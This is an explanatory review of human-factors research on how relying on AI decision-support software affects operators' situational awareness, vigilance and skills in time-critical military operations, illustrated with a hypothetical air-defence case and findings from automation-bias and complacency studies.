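# Reliance on AI and human situational awareness in time-critical military operations

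## What are situational awareness, reliance and vigilance?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to find targets, rank threats and propose actions. A person usually still makes the decision, and commanders rely on that person to notice when the AI is wrong. Human factors, the study of how people work with machines, examines how well people can do this with only seconds or minutes to spare. Researchers studied this question with autopilots and alarms decades before they studied it with AI targeting software.

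In a hypothetical case, an air-defence operator sits at a console on a base near a front line. Radar picks up an aircraft 40 kilometres away, flying towards the base at 250 metres a second, a speed consistent with either a fighter or an airliner. The software labels it hostile. A hostile aircraft could release its weapons at 28 kilometres, so the operator has 48 seconds to accept the label and fire, or reject it and hold fire. The software based the label on the aircraft's speed, its heading and the lack of a signal from its transponder, the radio device that identifies a friendly aircraft when a ground station queries it. Twenty minutes earlier, the operator heard over the radio that a pilot from the home squadron had an electrical fault, but the software does not process voice radio.

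The software in this scene is an AI decision-support system (AI-DSS), which sorts data, assesses a situation or recommends an action, but leaves the decision to a person. The operator's situational awareness (SA) is what she knows about the aircraft and the sky around it. Reliance means acting on the system's output, or lack of output, without a full check. She relies on the software if she fires because of the label or ignores another aircraft because no alert appeared. Time pressure means that a full check would take longer than the time available. Phoning the squadron and comparing the track with the day's flight schedule might take three minutes, and she has less than one.

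Vigilance is sustained attention to rare events, in this case the machine's errors. If the software mislabels one track in a hundred and an operator sees forty tracks a shift, she will see about two errors in a five-shift week, and nothing on the screen will distinguish them from the other 198 labels.

### The three levels of awareness, and how to measure them

The standard definition of SA comes from Mica Endsley, an engineer who later served as chief scientist of the US Air Force. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review of research on people working with AI, uses it too. It has three levels:

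1. Perception: knowing what is present. The operator sees one aircraft, its speed and heading, and the missing transponder reply.
2. Comprehension: knowing what it means. She connects the missing reply with the radio message and realises that this could be the pilot with the electrical fault.
3. Projection: knowing what will probably happen next. A friendly pilot coming home should soon slow down and turn into the approach lane, while an attacker will probably hold course. She now knows what to watch for in the next 20 seconds.

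A person can do well at one level and badly at the next. An operator who reads every number on the screen correctly may still not realize that the aircraft is friendly. Unlike the radar plot, the label "hostile" provides a ready-made interpretation, which she can adopt without doing the second level, comprehension, herself.

Researchers cannot see awareness directly, so they question people about it. The best-known method is Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The experimenter freezes a simulation at a random moment, so that participants cannot prepare for the questions, and hides the displays. The experimenter then asks, for example, how many aircraft are within 50 kilometres, which of them threatens the base, and where the northernmost one will be in a minute, and compares each answer with the simulator's record. *Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique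 (SAGAT)*, an unsigned guide, explains that experimenters freeze the simulation because people who answer after the event forget, reconstruct what they must have known, and generalise too much.

Self-ratings are easier to collect. In the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), for example, participants score their own awareness on a set of scales. But people do not know what they have missed, so an operator who never noticed a second aircraft will not lower her score for it. Participants also tend to give higher ratings after a run that happened to end well.

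Task scores have a different weakness, which is serious for this subject. An operator who accepts every label from software that is right 99 times in 100 will score 99 per cent, even if she knows nothing about what is in the sky. Scores can also lead to circular reasoning, in which lost awareness explains the operator's error and the error is the proof that she lost awareness. Accident investigators often have to rely on this kind of inference. A SAGAT score avoids the problem because the experimenter collects it before anyone knows how the run will end.

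Most measures of SA are based on a particular model of it, as Salmon and colleagues point out in *Measuring Situation Awareness in Complex Systems*, so SAGAT is not neutral either. It follows Endsley's three levels, while SART follows a model that gives weight to the demands on a person's attention. SAGAT also tests memory. A good operator may not remember an aircraft's altitude because she knows exactly where to look it up, so some researchers prefer to leave the display on and time the answers. Because researchers cannot pause a battle to ask questions, direct measurements of SA come almost entirely from simulators, and studies of real operations rely on logs, interviews and inference.

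### What the software does

How much situational awareness an operator still has to build depends on which part of the job is automated. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four stages and offers a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far.

| Stage | What the software does | Military example | What the person still does |
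|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering | Collects and filters data | Pulls together intercepted messages, satellite images and social media posts about one area | Works out what the data mean |
| Analysing | Assesses what the data mean | Estimates the harm to civilians from a strike on a given site | Decides what to do about it |
| Recommending | Picks or ranks options | Matches a target with an available aircraft and munition | Accepts, changes or rejects the option |
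| Acting | Carries out the choice | A warship's Phalanx gun, in automatic mode, fires at an incoming missile | Stops it, if there is time |

An AI-DSS does not do what the last row describes. The first three examples come from a scenario in *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. An analyst picks a target from a ranked list and asks for ways to strike it. When the target gets ready to move, the analyst asks again, this time only for options that use forces already in the area. The system proposes a munition with a larger blast radius and gives a new estimate of the harm to civilians. The analyst, the commander and a military lawyer weigh that harm against the chance that the target escapes. They make the decision, but the list, the options and the estimate of harm all came from the same system.

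The degree of automation is how much of a task the machine does, counting both the stage it reaches and its authority at each stage. Authority can vary a lot within a stage. At the analysis stage, the console in the example could show three possible identities for the aircraft with odds for each, or just the word "hostile", which leaves the operator less to think about.

Two more terms describe what may happen as the degree of automation rises. The out-of-the-loop problem occurs when people who have been watching a machine do the work take over slowly or poorly. The routine-failure trade-off is the finding that more automation improves results when the automation works and worsens them when it fails. Researchers also call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the taller the tree, the harder it falls.

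### Trust, reliance and their failures

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) treats trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, though people often use the words interchangeably. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Attitudes lead to intentions, and intentions lead to actions only if circumstances allow. An operator may trust a tool but lack the time to switch it on. She may also distrust the label on her screen but act on it anyway, because she can't find anything better in the 48 seconds she has. Predicting her behaviour from a questionnaire about trust would give the wrong answer in both cases.

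People can rely on automation too much or too little, and Lee and See give examples of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when the automated navigation failed, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Rejecting machine advice that is good enough to follow is usually called algorithm aversion. In a military setting, it could mean holding fire on a real attacker.

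Lee and See want trust to fit the machine. Part of this is calibration, meaning that the level of trust matches what the machine can do. They also want trust to have resolution, so that if enemy jamming cuts the software's accuracy from 99 to 70 per cent, the operator's trust drops considerably. Trust should have specificity too, because the same software may be excellent at recognising cruise missiles and poor at recognising damaged friendly aircraft. The question "Do you trust the system?" is too general to measure either resolution or specificity.

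Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* distinguishes compliance, which is acting when a warning sounds, from reliance in a narrow sense, which is holding back as long as no warning sounds. The two deserve different amounts of trust. Suppose 1,000 aircraft pass the base and 10 are hostile. The software flags 9 of those 10, and it wrongly flags 1 per cent of the 990 harmless ones, or about 10 aircraft. It is right about 989 of the 1,000 aircraft, but fewer than half of its alerts (9 of 19) are correct. When it gives no alert, the aircraft is harmless 980 times out of 981. An operator who has heard only that the system is "99 per cent accurate" knows neither of these rates. In practice the two responses also affect each other, since frequent false alarms can make people less willing to rely on the system's silence.

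Each response can lead to a different kind of error. An operator who follows wrong machine advice makes a commission error, such as firing on the pilot with the electrical fault. Failing to act because the machine raised no alert is an omission error, as when a real attacker gets through because the software classified it as an airliner.

Many such errors come from complacency or automation bias. Complacency is checking an automated task less often than its error rate and stakes require. Automation bias is giving machine output more weight than its accuracy warrants. Researchers had mostly treated the two separately until Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). It reviewed the studies together and proposed a single model, based on attention, to explain both. The distinction is still useful, because a complacent operator never opens the flight schedule,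 while an operator with automation bias may open it, find a friendly aircraft due back at that hour, and fire anyway because the screen shows "hostile".

Appropriate reliance means following correct advice and rejecting wrong advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that tried to measure it, and they warn that neither trust scores nor simple agreement with the machine is an adequate measure. Suppose software gives 100 yes-or-no identifications, of which 90 are right, and two operators each agree with it 90 per cent of the time. The first accepts the 90 right answers and rejects the 10 wrong ones, so she makes no errors. The second accepts all 10 wrong answers and rejects 10 right ones, so she makes 20 errors, twice as many as the software would have made alone. To distinguish between such operators, most of the studies had participants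 answer first, then see the advice, then answer again.

There are two reasons to be careful with this standard. Twenty of the 22 studies tested novices, so their results may not carry over to trained crews. The definition also depends on whether the advice in each case turned out to be correct. An operator with no time and no contrary evidence may reasonably follow a very accurate system, yet still count as having over-relied when it is wrong.

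### The claim and its rival

The claim under examination is that a human check works only if the human knows something the machine did not supply, and that relying on the machine reduces that knowledge.

The first part is close to a matter of logic. If the operator's whole picture of the aircraft comes from the label, then her picture is wrong whenever the label is wrong, and her agreement adds nothing. She needs some other source. It could be the radio message, or it could be experience that lets her read the same radar data differently. The chance that an error gets past both of them is

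$$P(\text{error gets through}) = P(\text{machine errs}) \times P(\text{person misses it} \mid \text{machine errs})$$

If the machine mislabels 1 per cent of tracks and the operator misses a fifth of those errors, 2 wrong labels per 1,000 tracks get through. If she misses nine-tenths of them, 9 get through, almost as many as the 10 that would get through with no operator.

The second part is an empirical claim about people. Endsley makes this claim in comments to the US standards agency NIST, arguing that AI, like earlier automation, can lower people's awareness and their ability to oversee the AI, because low vigilance and a lack of active engagement leave them out of the loop. Rosen and Anderson-Samways add that military AI-DSS produce recommendations that people can hardly verify independently under time pressure.

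Even if both parts are true, people should not necessarily rely on machines less. Suppose a better system errs on only 0.1 per cent of tracks, and operators rely on it so heavily that they catch none of its errors. Then 1 track in 1,000 keeps a wrong label, half as many as with the worse machine and the watchful operator. The trade-off is harmful when the machine is less reliable than its users have come to expect, for instance because an enemy is trying to deceive it.

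The rival claim is that AI raises awareness because it can handle more data than people can. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, despite their worries, accept that these systems can give armed forces a more comprehensive view of the battlefield, faster than human analysts could. The National Academies go further and conclude that AI that helps people understand events, above all by integrating large and varied datasets, will be the most useful kind and the least likely to put them out of the loop. The example would support this claim if the operator had come on shift ten minutes earlier, too late to hear the radio message, and the software transcribed voice radio and showed "possible friendly, electrical fault reported". The display would then contain the missing fact, which the operator would not otherwise know.

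The rival claim is probably strongest for perception, where the problem is the volume of information. It is weaker for some kinds of projection. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes predictions based on physical laws from predictions about what people will do, which lack accurate models and direct data. Software can work out where an aircraft will be in 20 seconds if it holds its course, but it is much harder to compute whether the pilot means to attack.

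Both claims can be right, but about different moments. An operator with AI may know more than an unaided one about the 99 tracks that the software labels correctly, and less about the hundredth. An average score would not show this difference. A fair test has to include cases in which the software is wrong, and measure what the operator knew at that point beyond what was on the screen.

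## How does relying on a machine weaken a person's grasp of the situation?

Relying on a machine can weaken a person's grasp of the situation in at least six ways, some much faster than others. Two can happen within a single decision. A label such as "hostile" can change how an operator interprets the evidence, and the software can leave important evidence off her screen. Over a watch, her attention moves to other work, she becomes less alert to rare events, and she remembers less of what the machine did than of what she did herself. Over months or years, she loses skills. Shorter shifts might help with tired attention, but they would not change how the label affects her reading of the evidence.

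### Within one decision

People who see an answer before they study the evidence tend to stay close to that answer, an effect psychologists call anchoring. The air-defence operator reads "hostile" first, so she tests that idea. Much of what she looks at next is ambiguous. A steady heading fits both an attacker and a pilot with an electrical fault who is trying to get home, but she counts it in favour of the label. If the aircraft then slows slightly, she may put that down to radar noise.

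The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product, but the experimenters had only simulated the product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

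| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but the most experienced readers still got more than half of these images wrong. These figures compare wrong suggestions with correct ones, not with unaided reading, so part of the gap comes from the help that correct suggestions gave. Only a very bad real product would be wrong on 12 images in 40. Ratings alone also cannot show why a reader gave a wrong answer. The suggestion may have changed how she saw the image, or she may have seen it correctly but trusted the product over her own judgment.

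Software can also hide the evidence of its own mistake. It reduces thousands of measurements to one track with a one-word label, and the operator works from those. If the mistake comes from something the software dropped or never received, like the radio message about the electrical fault, the display lacks the fact that would reveal it. The operator can't notice that missing fact, however hard she tries to resist the label.

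Military systems weaken a person's grasp of the situation partly on purpose. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, writes that complex systems have "progressively shielded the humans from large swaths of data". Kahn does not think this is a mistake in itself, since people under stress can handle only so much information, and sometimes the machine is better at the task. For example, US Navy F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because the flight computer sets the aircraft's attitude more reliably than they can, and manual corrections make a crash more likely.

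The danger is greatest when automation hides a problem that is still growing. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described how this happens in industrial plants. An automatic controller compensates for a fault as it develops, so the readings look normal until the controller can no longer compensate. The operator then discovers the problem late, when it is at its worst. A tracking program that filled gaps in radar coverage by extrapolation could have the same effect, because the operator would see a smooth line where the radar had detected nothing. Bainbridge concluded that automatic systems should fail obviously.

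Some designers now want to filter more when people are busy. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, propose software for the submarine sailor who watches a cybersecurity display covering nearly a thousand devices. It would estimate the sailor's workload from data such as the boat's depth and the number of nearby vessels, and hold back low-value alerts when the workload is high. This is sensible because the sailor's attention is limited, but Conklin and colleagues say a real intrusion also does the most damage at the busiest moments. Their design therefore lets more alerts through when the boat's communications are active, and it stores every hidden alert for a later audit, which would help the next watch more than the current one. The proposal has not yet been tested in an experiment.

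### Over a watch

When software takes over a task, the operator usually turns to other waiting tasks, which is a large part of what automation is for. In one study that Bainbridge cites, pilots dealing with an aircraft emergency reported more planning when the autopilot was on. But the operator also checks the automated task less often, so she can miss a failure that begins between checks.

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence of this effect. Forty people used a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They did a tracking task and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions. They also had to catch any malfunction the routine missed. The share of malfunctions the routine detected stayed either high or low throughout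 for some participants, and alternated between the two every ten minutes for others.

After about 20 minutes, the people whose routine had a fixed detection rate were substantially worse at noticing its misses. When monitoring was the only task, people were very good at noticing the misses, and the routine's reliability made no difference.

So people seem to monitor well if they have nothing else to do, at least for the 30 minutes that each simulator session lasted. This may be consistent with research on vigilance. Bainbridge, citing experiments that Norman Mackworth published in 1950, writes that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Real failures can also be far rarer than failures in a laboratory. The air-defence operator, for example, sees about two wrong labels a week. Plants have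 tried to hold operators' attention by making them keep a log, but Bainbridge points out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

An operator who does notice that something is wrong needs to know what has been going on, and people who have only watched know less than people who have been doing the work. An operator who classifies an aircraft herself works through all three levels of awareness and remembers the results, which help with her next decision. If the software classifies it, she gets the answer without those intermediate results. Bainbridge connects this with memory research, which suggests that people remember information better the more they process its meaning. A display so clear that operators don't have to think about it could therefore leave them knowing less about the situation.

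In 1995 Endsley and Kiris tested whether relying on automation lowers situational awareness, using a navigation task partly automated by an expert system, an early kind of AI. When the system failed, people with lower awareness took longer to make decisions. Of several explanations for the lower awareness, they thought a shift from active to passive processing was the most likely. How much control people had over the automation made a large difference. The slowdown was greatest in a group whose system carried out its own proposals once the person consented, which is close to the way many people imagine a human approving an AI's recommendation.

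Regaining an understanding of the situation takes time, and the air-defence operator has only 48 seconds. Bainbridge reports that operators who ran plants by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.

People can still check a system actively while supervising it. Lorenz and colleagues found in 2002 that people coped better with a total failure when their system had been acting on its own unless they vetoed it. Those people had spent more time checking its diagnoses. But the system also waited a fixed period for a veto, which guaranteed them time to check, and it is unclear how much of the benefit came from that.

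### The feedback loop, and why steady accuracy is a problem

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 model links most of these effects through attention. It starts with complacency potential, their term for a person's current tendency to check a machine less. That tendency depends on the machine (its accuracy, its consistency and how much of the task it does), the person (attitudes to technology, for example) and the circumstances, especially how much other work there is. A strong tendency leads the person to skip checks or make them without concentrating. This has no consequences if the machine is right, but if it is wrong, the person has lost awareness of the situation and makes an omission or commission error.

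The model also contains a feedback loop. Each time a person checks less and nothing goes wrong, they are likely to check even less the next time. A visible failure tends to make them check more.

The trouble is that nothing goes wrong most of the time. Suppose the operator accepts all forty labels in a shift without any check, and the software is wrong once in a hundred. The chance that she gets through the shift without an error is

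$$0.99^{40} \approx 0.67$$

On two shifts in three, the operator would find no errors and learn that checking was a waste of effort. If the software is wrong once in a thousand times, that rises to 96 shifts in 100. Practice with reliable software may reinforce this lesson, which could be why Parasuraman and Manzey found that practice does not cure complacency. They found it in experts as well as novices. An operator can be skilled at identifying aircraft without having seen the software fail.

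This helps to explain why people miss a larger share of a machine's failures when its accuracy is steadily high than when it varies. They may still make fewer errors overall, because there are fewer failures to miss. When performance changes every ten minutes, the user keeps seeing evidence that the machine is fallible and can't settle into one rate of checking. But high accuracy is only part of the explanation, because some participants in the 1993 experiment had a routine that was steadily poor, and the abstract attributes the complacency to constant reliability, whether high or low. People may get used to a machine that behaves the same way all the time.

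An enemy could exploit this by jamming the software, because an operator used to its normal accuracy has to notice the drop before responding to it. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (2024), a study in which participants classified vessels, raises the possibility that people with a heavy workload stop tracking a machine's reliability and fall back on their earlier judgement of it. This is conjecture, since the participants had only one task. A commander cannot simply make the software less consistent to keep people alert, because, as Bainbridge warned, operators will not trust a computer if someone artificially raises its failure rate.

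Taking away the operator's other duties would be a more natural response, but it may not work as well as the 1993 result suggests. In *Automation bias and verification complexity*, Lyell and Coiera (2017) screened 890 papers and reviewed 40, of which 6 came from health care. They found automation bias even when people had only one task, contrary to the prevailing view in human factors that it occurs only when people have several. In these cases, people typically had to make a diagnosis rather than monitor a system, and had difficulty verifying the machine's answer. Lyell and Coiera suggest that mental load is the common factor, whether it comes from other work or from checking the machine's answer.

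The evidence is patchy, because few of the studies reported whether the bias was statistically significant against a control group. A later experiment fits the pattern, at least on the importance of checking. In *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019) linked weaker checks of alerts to more errors among 120 medical students prescribing drugs with the help of alert software. Deciding whether an aircraft is hostile is also closer to diagnosis than to monitoring. Even an operator with no other tasks could accept a wrong label, because checking it is so hard.

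### Not looking, and looking without seeing

A person can miss contradicting evidence by not looking at it, or by looking at it without taking it in. To tell these apart, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, recorded what people looked at as well as what they decided. They ran two experiments with a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When a fault set off the alarm, participants had to diagnose it and order the right repair while keeping the cabin's atmosphere stable. Each reading stayed hidden until the participant clicked on it, and then appeared for ten seconds, so the computer's log showed which readings each person had opened.

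The first experiment had 56 engineering students in four groups of 14. One group worked without help, and the other three had an automated aid. The aid only diagnosed faults for one group, also listed actions to take for another, and for the last also carried out those actions once the student confirmed. Everyone worked by hand in the first and last of five 40-minute blocks. In the middle three, the aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then got one wrong. The experimenters had told the students that the aid was not perfect and had warned them to check its diagnoses.

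While the aid worked, correct diagnoses rose from between 81 and 86 per cent to about 100 per cent, compared with 91 per cent in the group without an aid. But when the aid misdiagnosed a fault, 18 of the 42 students with an aid followed the wrong diagnosis. Of the 14 who worked by hand, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly.

Seven of those 18 students had not opened all the readings they needed. The other 11 had opened every one, and the readings plainly contradicted the diagnosis. Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, while those who followed the wrong diagnosis spent no longer than usual.

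The second experiment tested whether such people had really failed to take in what they looked at. This time 88 students all used the most automated aid. As soon as a student accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis, the simulation stopped and the experimenters asked what the readings had shown, much as in a SAGAT test. Only 11 students followed the wrong diagnosis:

- 6 had not opened all the necessary readings.
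- 4 had opened them all but could not correctly report what they had seen.
- 1 could report the contradiction and had followed the aid anyway, without being able to give a clear reason.

Of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only 4 could not recall everything they had checked.

Manzey and colleagues call the middle case a "looking-but-not-seeing" effect. Three of those four students remembered a normal flow of nitrogen, as the wrong diagnosis implied, although the real flow was much lower. They may never have taken in the number, as Manzey and colleagues think, or they may have read it correctly and then misremembered it to fit the diagnosis, which would be closer to anchoring. Four people are too few to settle the question. In earlier studies with a similar task, the share of participants who followed a wrong diagnosis ranged from 21 to 75 per cent, and most of those who followed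 it had not checked it fully.

People who skip a check need different help from people who look at the evidence without taking it in. Someone who skips a check may do it if it takes fewer steps or if a rule requires it. In the first experiment, students completed 97.6 per cent of the necessary steps for faults that were easy to verify and 91.1 per cent for the hardest ones. Those with the most automated aid were the most likely to skip tests that required them to intervene in the system. But a rule that requires people to open the evidence would not help someone who already opens it all without taking it in, and a record of her clicks would look like proof of a careful check. She needs a reason to think about each reading, such as having to state what it means before she sees the machine's answer.

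Manzey and colleagues also tested the feedback loop by letting some students see the aid fail at the start of the session. Trust roughly followed the pattern expected from the loop, rising while the aid worked and falling sharply after a failure. It took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for a single early error. Students who had seen the early failure opened 97.4 per cent of the necessary readings, against 92.0 per cent for the others, and this gap lasted for the whole session even as their trust recovered. When the aid failed at the end, 2 of the 44 students who had seen the early failure followed the aid, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not.

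The evidence is weaker for the other half of the loop, in which each success makes people check less the next time. If that happens, people should make more errors after a long run of successes. Among students who had never seen the aid fail, 6 of 22 followed the wrong diagnosis after 5 correct ones, and 3 of 22 did so after 20. This difference is the opposite of what the loop predicts, and the length of the run had no significant effect overall. Students in the first experiment did open fewer readings over time, but they mostly dropped readings that were useful but not necessary, which is arguably just efficient. A few hours may be too short to see checking decline, or people may decide early on how much to check and not change it until something goes wrong.

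### Over months and years

In Bainbridge's best-known argument, designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator then has to watch the system and take over when it fails, and automation makes operators worse at both.

In Bainbridge's account, manual skill is the first thing to decline. An experienced plant operator changes the output of a process with a few well-timed actions, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. After a long period of only monitoring the process, the experienced operator may perform like the novice. If the readings swing after the operator takes over, they can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or they have misjudged their own action. Something has usually already gone wrong by then, so the operator needs more skill than average even though their own skill has declined.

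People also forget knowledge they do not use often. They learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, and classroom teaching alone does not replace this. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of the time were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, and that later generations would not have those skills. The same could happen in an air-defence unit. The first operators to use the software would have spent years classifying aircraft from raw radar data, but their successors might never have done it without the software's label.

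Another problem would remain however much people practised. An organisation installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than people do, faster and with more data, and then asks a person to confirm that those decisions are right. She can't repeat the calculation in the time available, so she can only judge whether the answer seems acceptable. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task". That is too strong if she has information of her own, such as the radio message, but it holds if she has only the software's inputs and less time to study them.

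This argument rests on studies of process plants and aviation, not on an experiment on skill loss. The experiments by Manzey and colleagues give it limited support over a much shorter period. When the aid was withdrawn in the last block, students who had used the diagnosis-only aid or the one that listed actions kept the oxygen level in range better than they had at the start. Students whose aid had also carried out the actions did slightly worse than at the start. Diagnosis did not get worse in any group, which counts against the argument because diagnosis is the part of the task most like identifying a target. However, these students had kept in practice by opening more than nine-tenths of the readings they needed to verify each diagnosis, and people who had stopped checking might have done worse. Manzey and colleagues caution that such effects usually develop over months and years, so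 a few hours in a laboratory may understate them.

For Bainbridge, the final irony is that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training. Their operators rarely have to step in, so they don't get the practice that dealing with alarms all day would give them and have to get it elsewhere.

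## How large is the trade-off, and does it hold for trained crews?

Individual experiments have given conflicting results on the routine-failure trade-off. In Endsley and Kiris's experiment, automation slowed people's decisions after a failure, while Lorenz and colleagues found that a system with more authority could help people cope. Most of these experiments were small, so none is conclusive on its own. In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey statistically pooled the results of 18 experiments in a meta-analysis. Researchers have since argued about whether its results, which come mostly from students, apply to professional crews.

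### What 18 experiments show together

Every experiment in the meta-analysis compared at least two systems that did different amounts of the same job. Within each experiment, Onnasch and colleagues ranked the systems by degree of automation, with working by hand ranked zero. They also ranked the same systems by results, such as how accurately people diagnosed faults with each one. Two systems shared a rank unless the difference between them was statistically significant.

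Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, measures how well two such rankings agree:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Suppose an experiment has three systems, A, B and C, in rising order of automation. If people do better with B than with A, and better still with C, all three pairs match the order of automation and tau is 1. If people do best with B, then C, then A, two pairs match and one doesn't, so tau is 1/3. If no differences are significant, tau is 0. When only some pairs tie, the formula needs a small correction. Onnasch and colleagues averaged tau across the experiments.

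| Measure | Experiments | Average tau | Single experiments, as automation increased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | 0.509 | 12 up, 3 no change, 1 down |
| Performance by hand after the machine stops | 9 | −0.337 | 1 up, 3 little or no change, 5 down |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.242 | 2 up, 4 no change, 6 down |
| Situational awareness | 11 | −0.294 | 2 up, 4 no change, 5 down |

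If there were no ties, 0.509 would mean that about three pairs in four agreed, and −0.337 that about two in three ran the opposite way. The averages for performance support the trade-off, and so does a comparison within experiments. Nine experiments measured performance both while the machine worked and after it stopped. In eight, more automation had a better effect on performance before the stop than after it. The ninth found no effect on either.

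Tau measures how consistently two things move together, but not how far they move. A system that raises accuracy from 80 to 82 per cent counts as much as one that raises it to 100 per cent, provided both differences are statistically significant. Onnasch and colleagues used ranks because few of the original papers reported the size of their effects. Their method may also understate the pattern, because it counts a real difference as zero if the experiment was too small to detect it. So the meta-analysis gives good evidence that the trade-off exists, at least in laboratories, but a commander can't use it to estimate how many more errors to expect.

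Individual experiments can give some idea of the size. In the life-support experiment by Manzey and colleagues, having an aid raised the share of correct diagnoses by about 9 percentage points while the aid was right, and lowered it by about 36 points when the aid was wrong. If *p* is the share of faults that the aid gets wrong, the gains and losses balance when

$$9(1-p) = 36p, \quad \text{so } p = 0.2$$

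On these figures, the aid would increase the number of correct diagnoses unless it was wrong more than one time in five. That threshold is rough, because people would probably check a worse aid more often, and one test fault isn't enough for a precise estimate. It also assumes that all errors are equally serious. If wrongly shooting down a friendly aircraft is much worse than the errors the aid prevents, the aid could do more harm than good at a far lower error rate.

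The evidence on SA is weaker than the evidence on performance. The average of −0.294 had a p-value of 0.049, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, but this came from a one-tailed test, which checks for an effect only in the predicted direction. A two-tailed test, which checks both directions, would give about 0.10. The result also depends heavily on one experiment, unpublished at the time, in which SA fell at every step. Without that experiment, the one-tailed p-value rises to about 0.10.

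The SA average also mixes different kinds of evidence. Onnasch and colleagues counted SAGAT scores, questionnaires, and errors such as following wrong advice. They treated such errors as a sign that people had lost awareness, which raises the problem of circular reasoning again.

More direct measurements sometimes show a loss of situational awareness. In a simulation of a coastal trading vessel in the Baltic, people at the helm had lower SAGAT scores with the autopilot on than when they steered by hand. High workload lowered the scores further. Scores for projection fell more than those for perception or comprehension, which would matter to an air-defence operator who has to judge what an aircraft will do in the next 20 seconds.

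### The step from analysing to recommending

Onnasch and colleagues also looked for the point at which the trade-off becomes steep. Six of their experiments compared systems that only gathered or analysed information with systems that recommended or took actions. In these, the average tau was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after the machine stopped. They concluded that people are much more vulnerable to a failure once the machine helps choose the action or chooses it alone. Their explanation is that choosing actions themselves keeps people aware of the situation.

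This led them to doubt the common advice that a medium degree of automation is best. They found no degree below which automation brought benefits without costs. They advised designers who are seriously worried about breakdowns to keep people involved in choosing and carrying out actions.

The −0.90 figure is less reliable than it looks because only two of the six experiments measured manual performance after the machine stopped. Onnasch and Manzey worked on both. In one of them, the life-support experiment, the drop came one stage later, between the machine recommending actions and carrying them out.

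The evidence for a boundary between analysing and recommending is better for cases where the machine keeps running but gives wrong advice. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) describes two experiments on military tasks. In the earlier one, by Crocoll and Coury (1990), participants had to identify aircraft and decide whether to engage them. The software gave some participants status information about a target and gave others a recommended identification. Both were sometimes wrong, but wrong recommendations did more damage than wrong status information.

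Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) tested the idea more thoroughly with a simulated ground battle. The screen showed a map with enemy units, friendly battalions, artillery and a headquarters. Participants had to find the most dangerous enemy unit and choose a friendly unit to attack it. They used four kinds of software:

- The information aid listed possible pairings of enemy and friendly units, with facts such as the distances between them, and left the choice to the participant.
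- The weakest decision aid listed every pairing in order of priority.
- A stronger decision aid showed only the top three.
- The strongest showed only the best one.

The software was right either 80 or 60 per cent of the time. When it was right, all four kinds of aid made decisions more accurate. The decision aids helped more than the information aid, and they helped most when they showed only the best option. The decision aids also made decisions significantly faster, which is a large part of their appeal to armed forces. But when the software was wrong, accuracy fell sharply with all three decision aids and did not fall with the information aid.

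The weakest decision aid showed every option and differed from the information aid mainly in ranking them by priority, but the ranking was enough to mislead people. A targeting system that shows an analyst a complete but ranked list could have the same effect. If so, giving people more options would do little to protect against the loss, which comes from letting the machine rate the options.

Wrong advice also did more harm when the software was right 80 per cent of the time than when it was right 60 per cent of the time. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo attribute this to wrong advice being rarer, though the more accurate software may still give better results overall because it is wrong half as often.

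Some displays are hard to place in the four-stage model. The word "hostile" on the air-defence console can be classed as analysis, since it describes the aircraft and does not tell the operator to fire. It can also be classed as automating the decision, which is how Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo class the almost identical recommended identification in Crocoll and Coury's experiment. If a unit's rules make firing the normal response to a hostile aircraft, the label is in effect a recommendation to fire.

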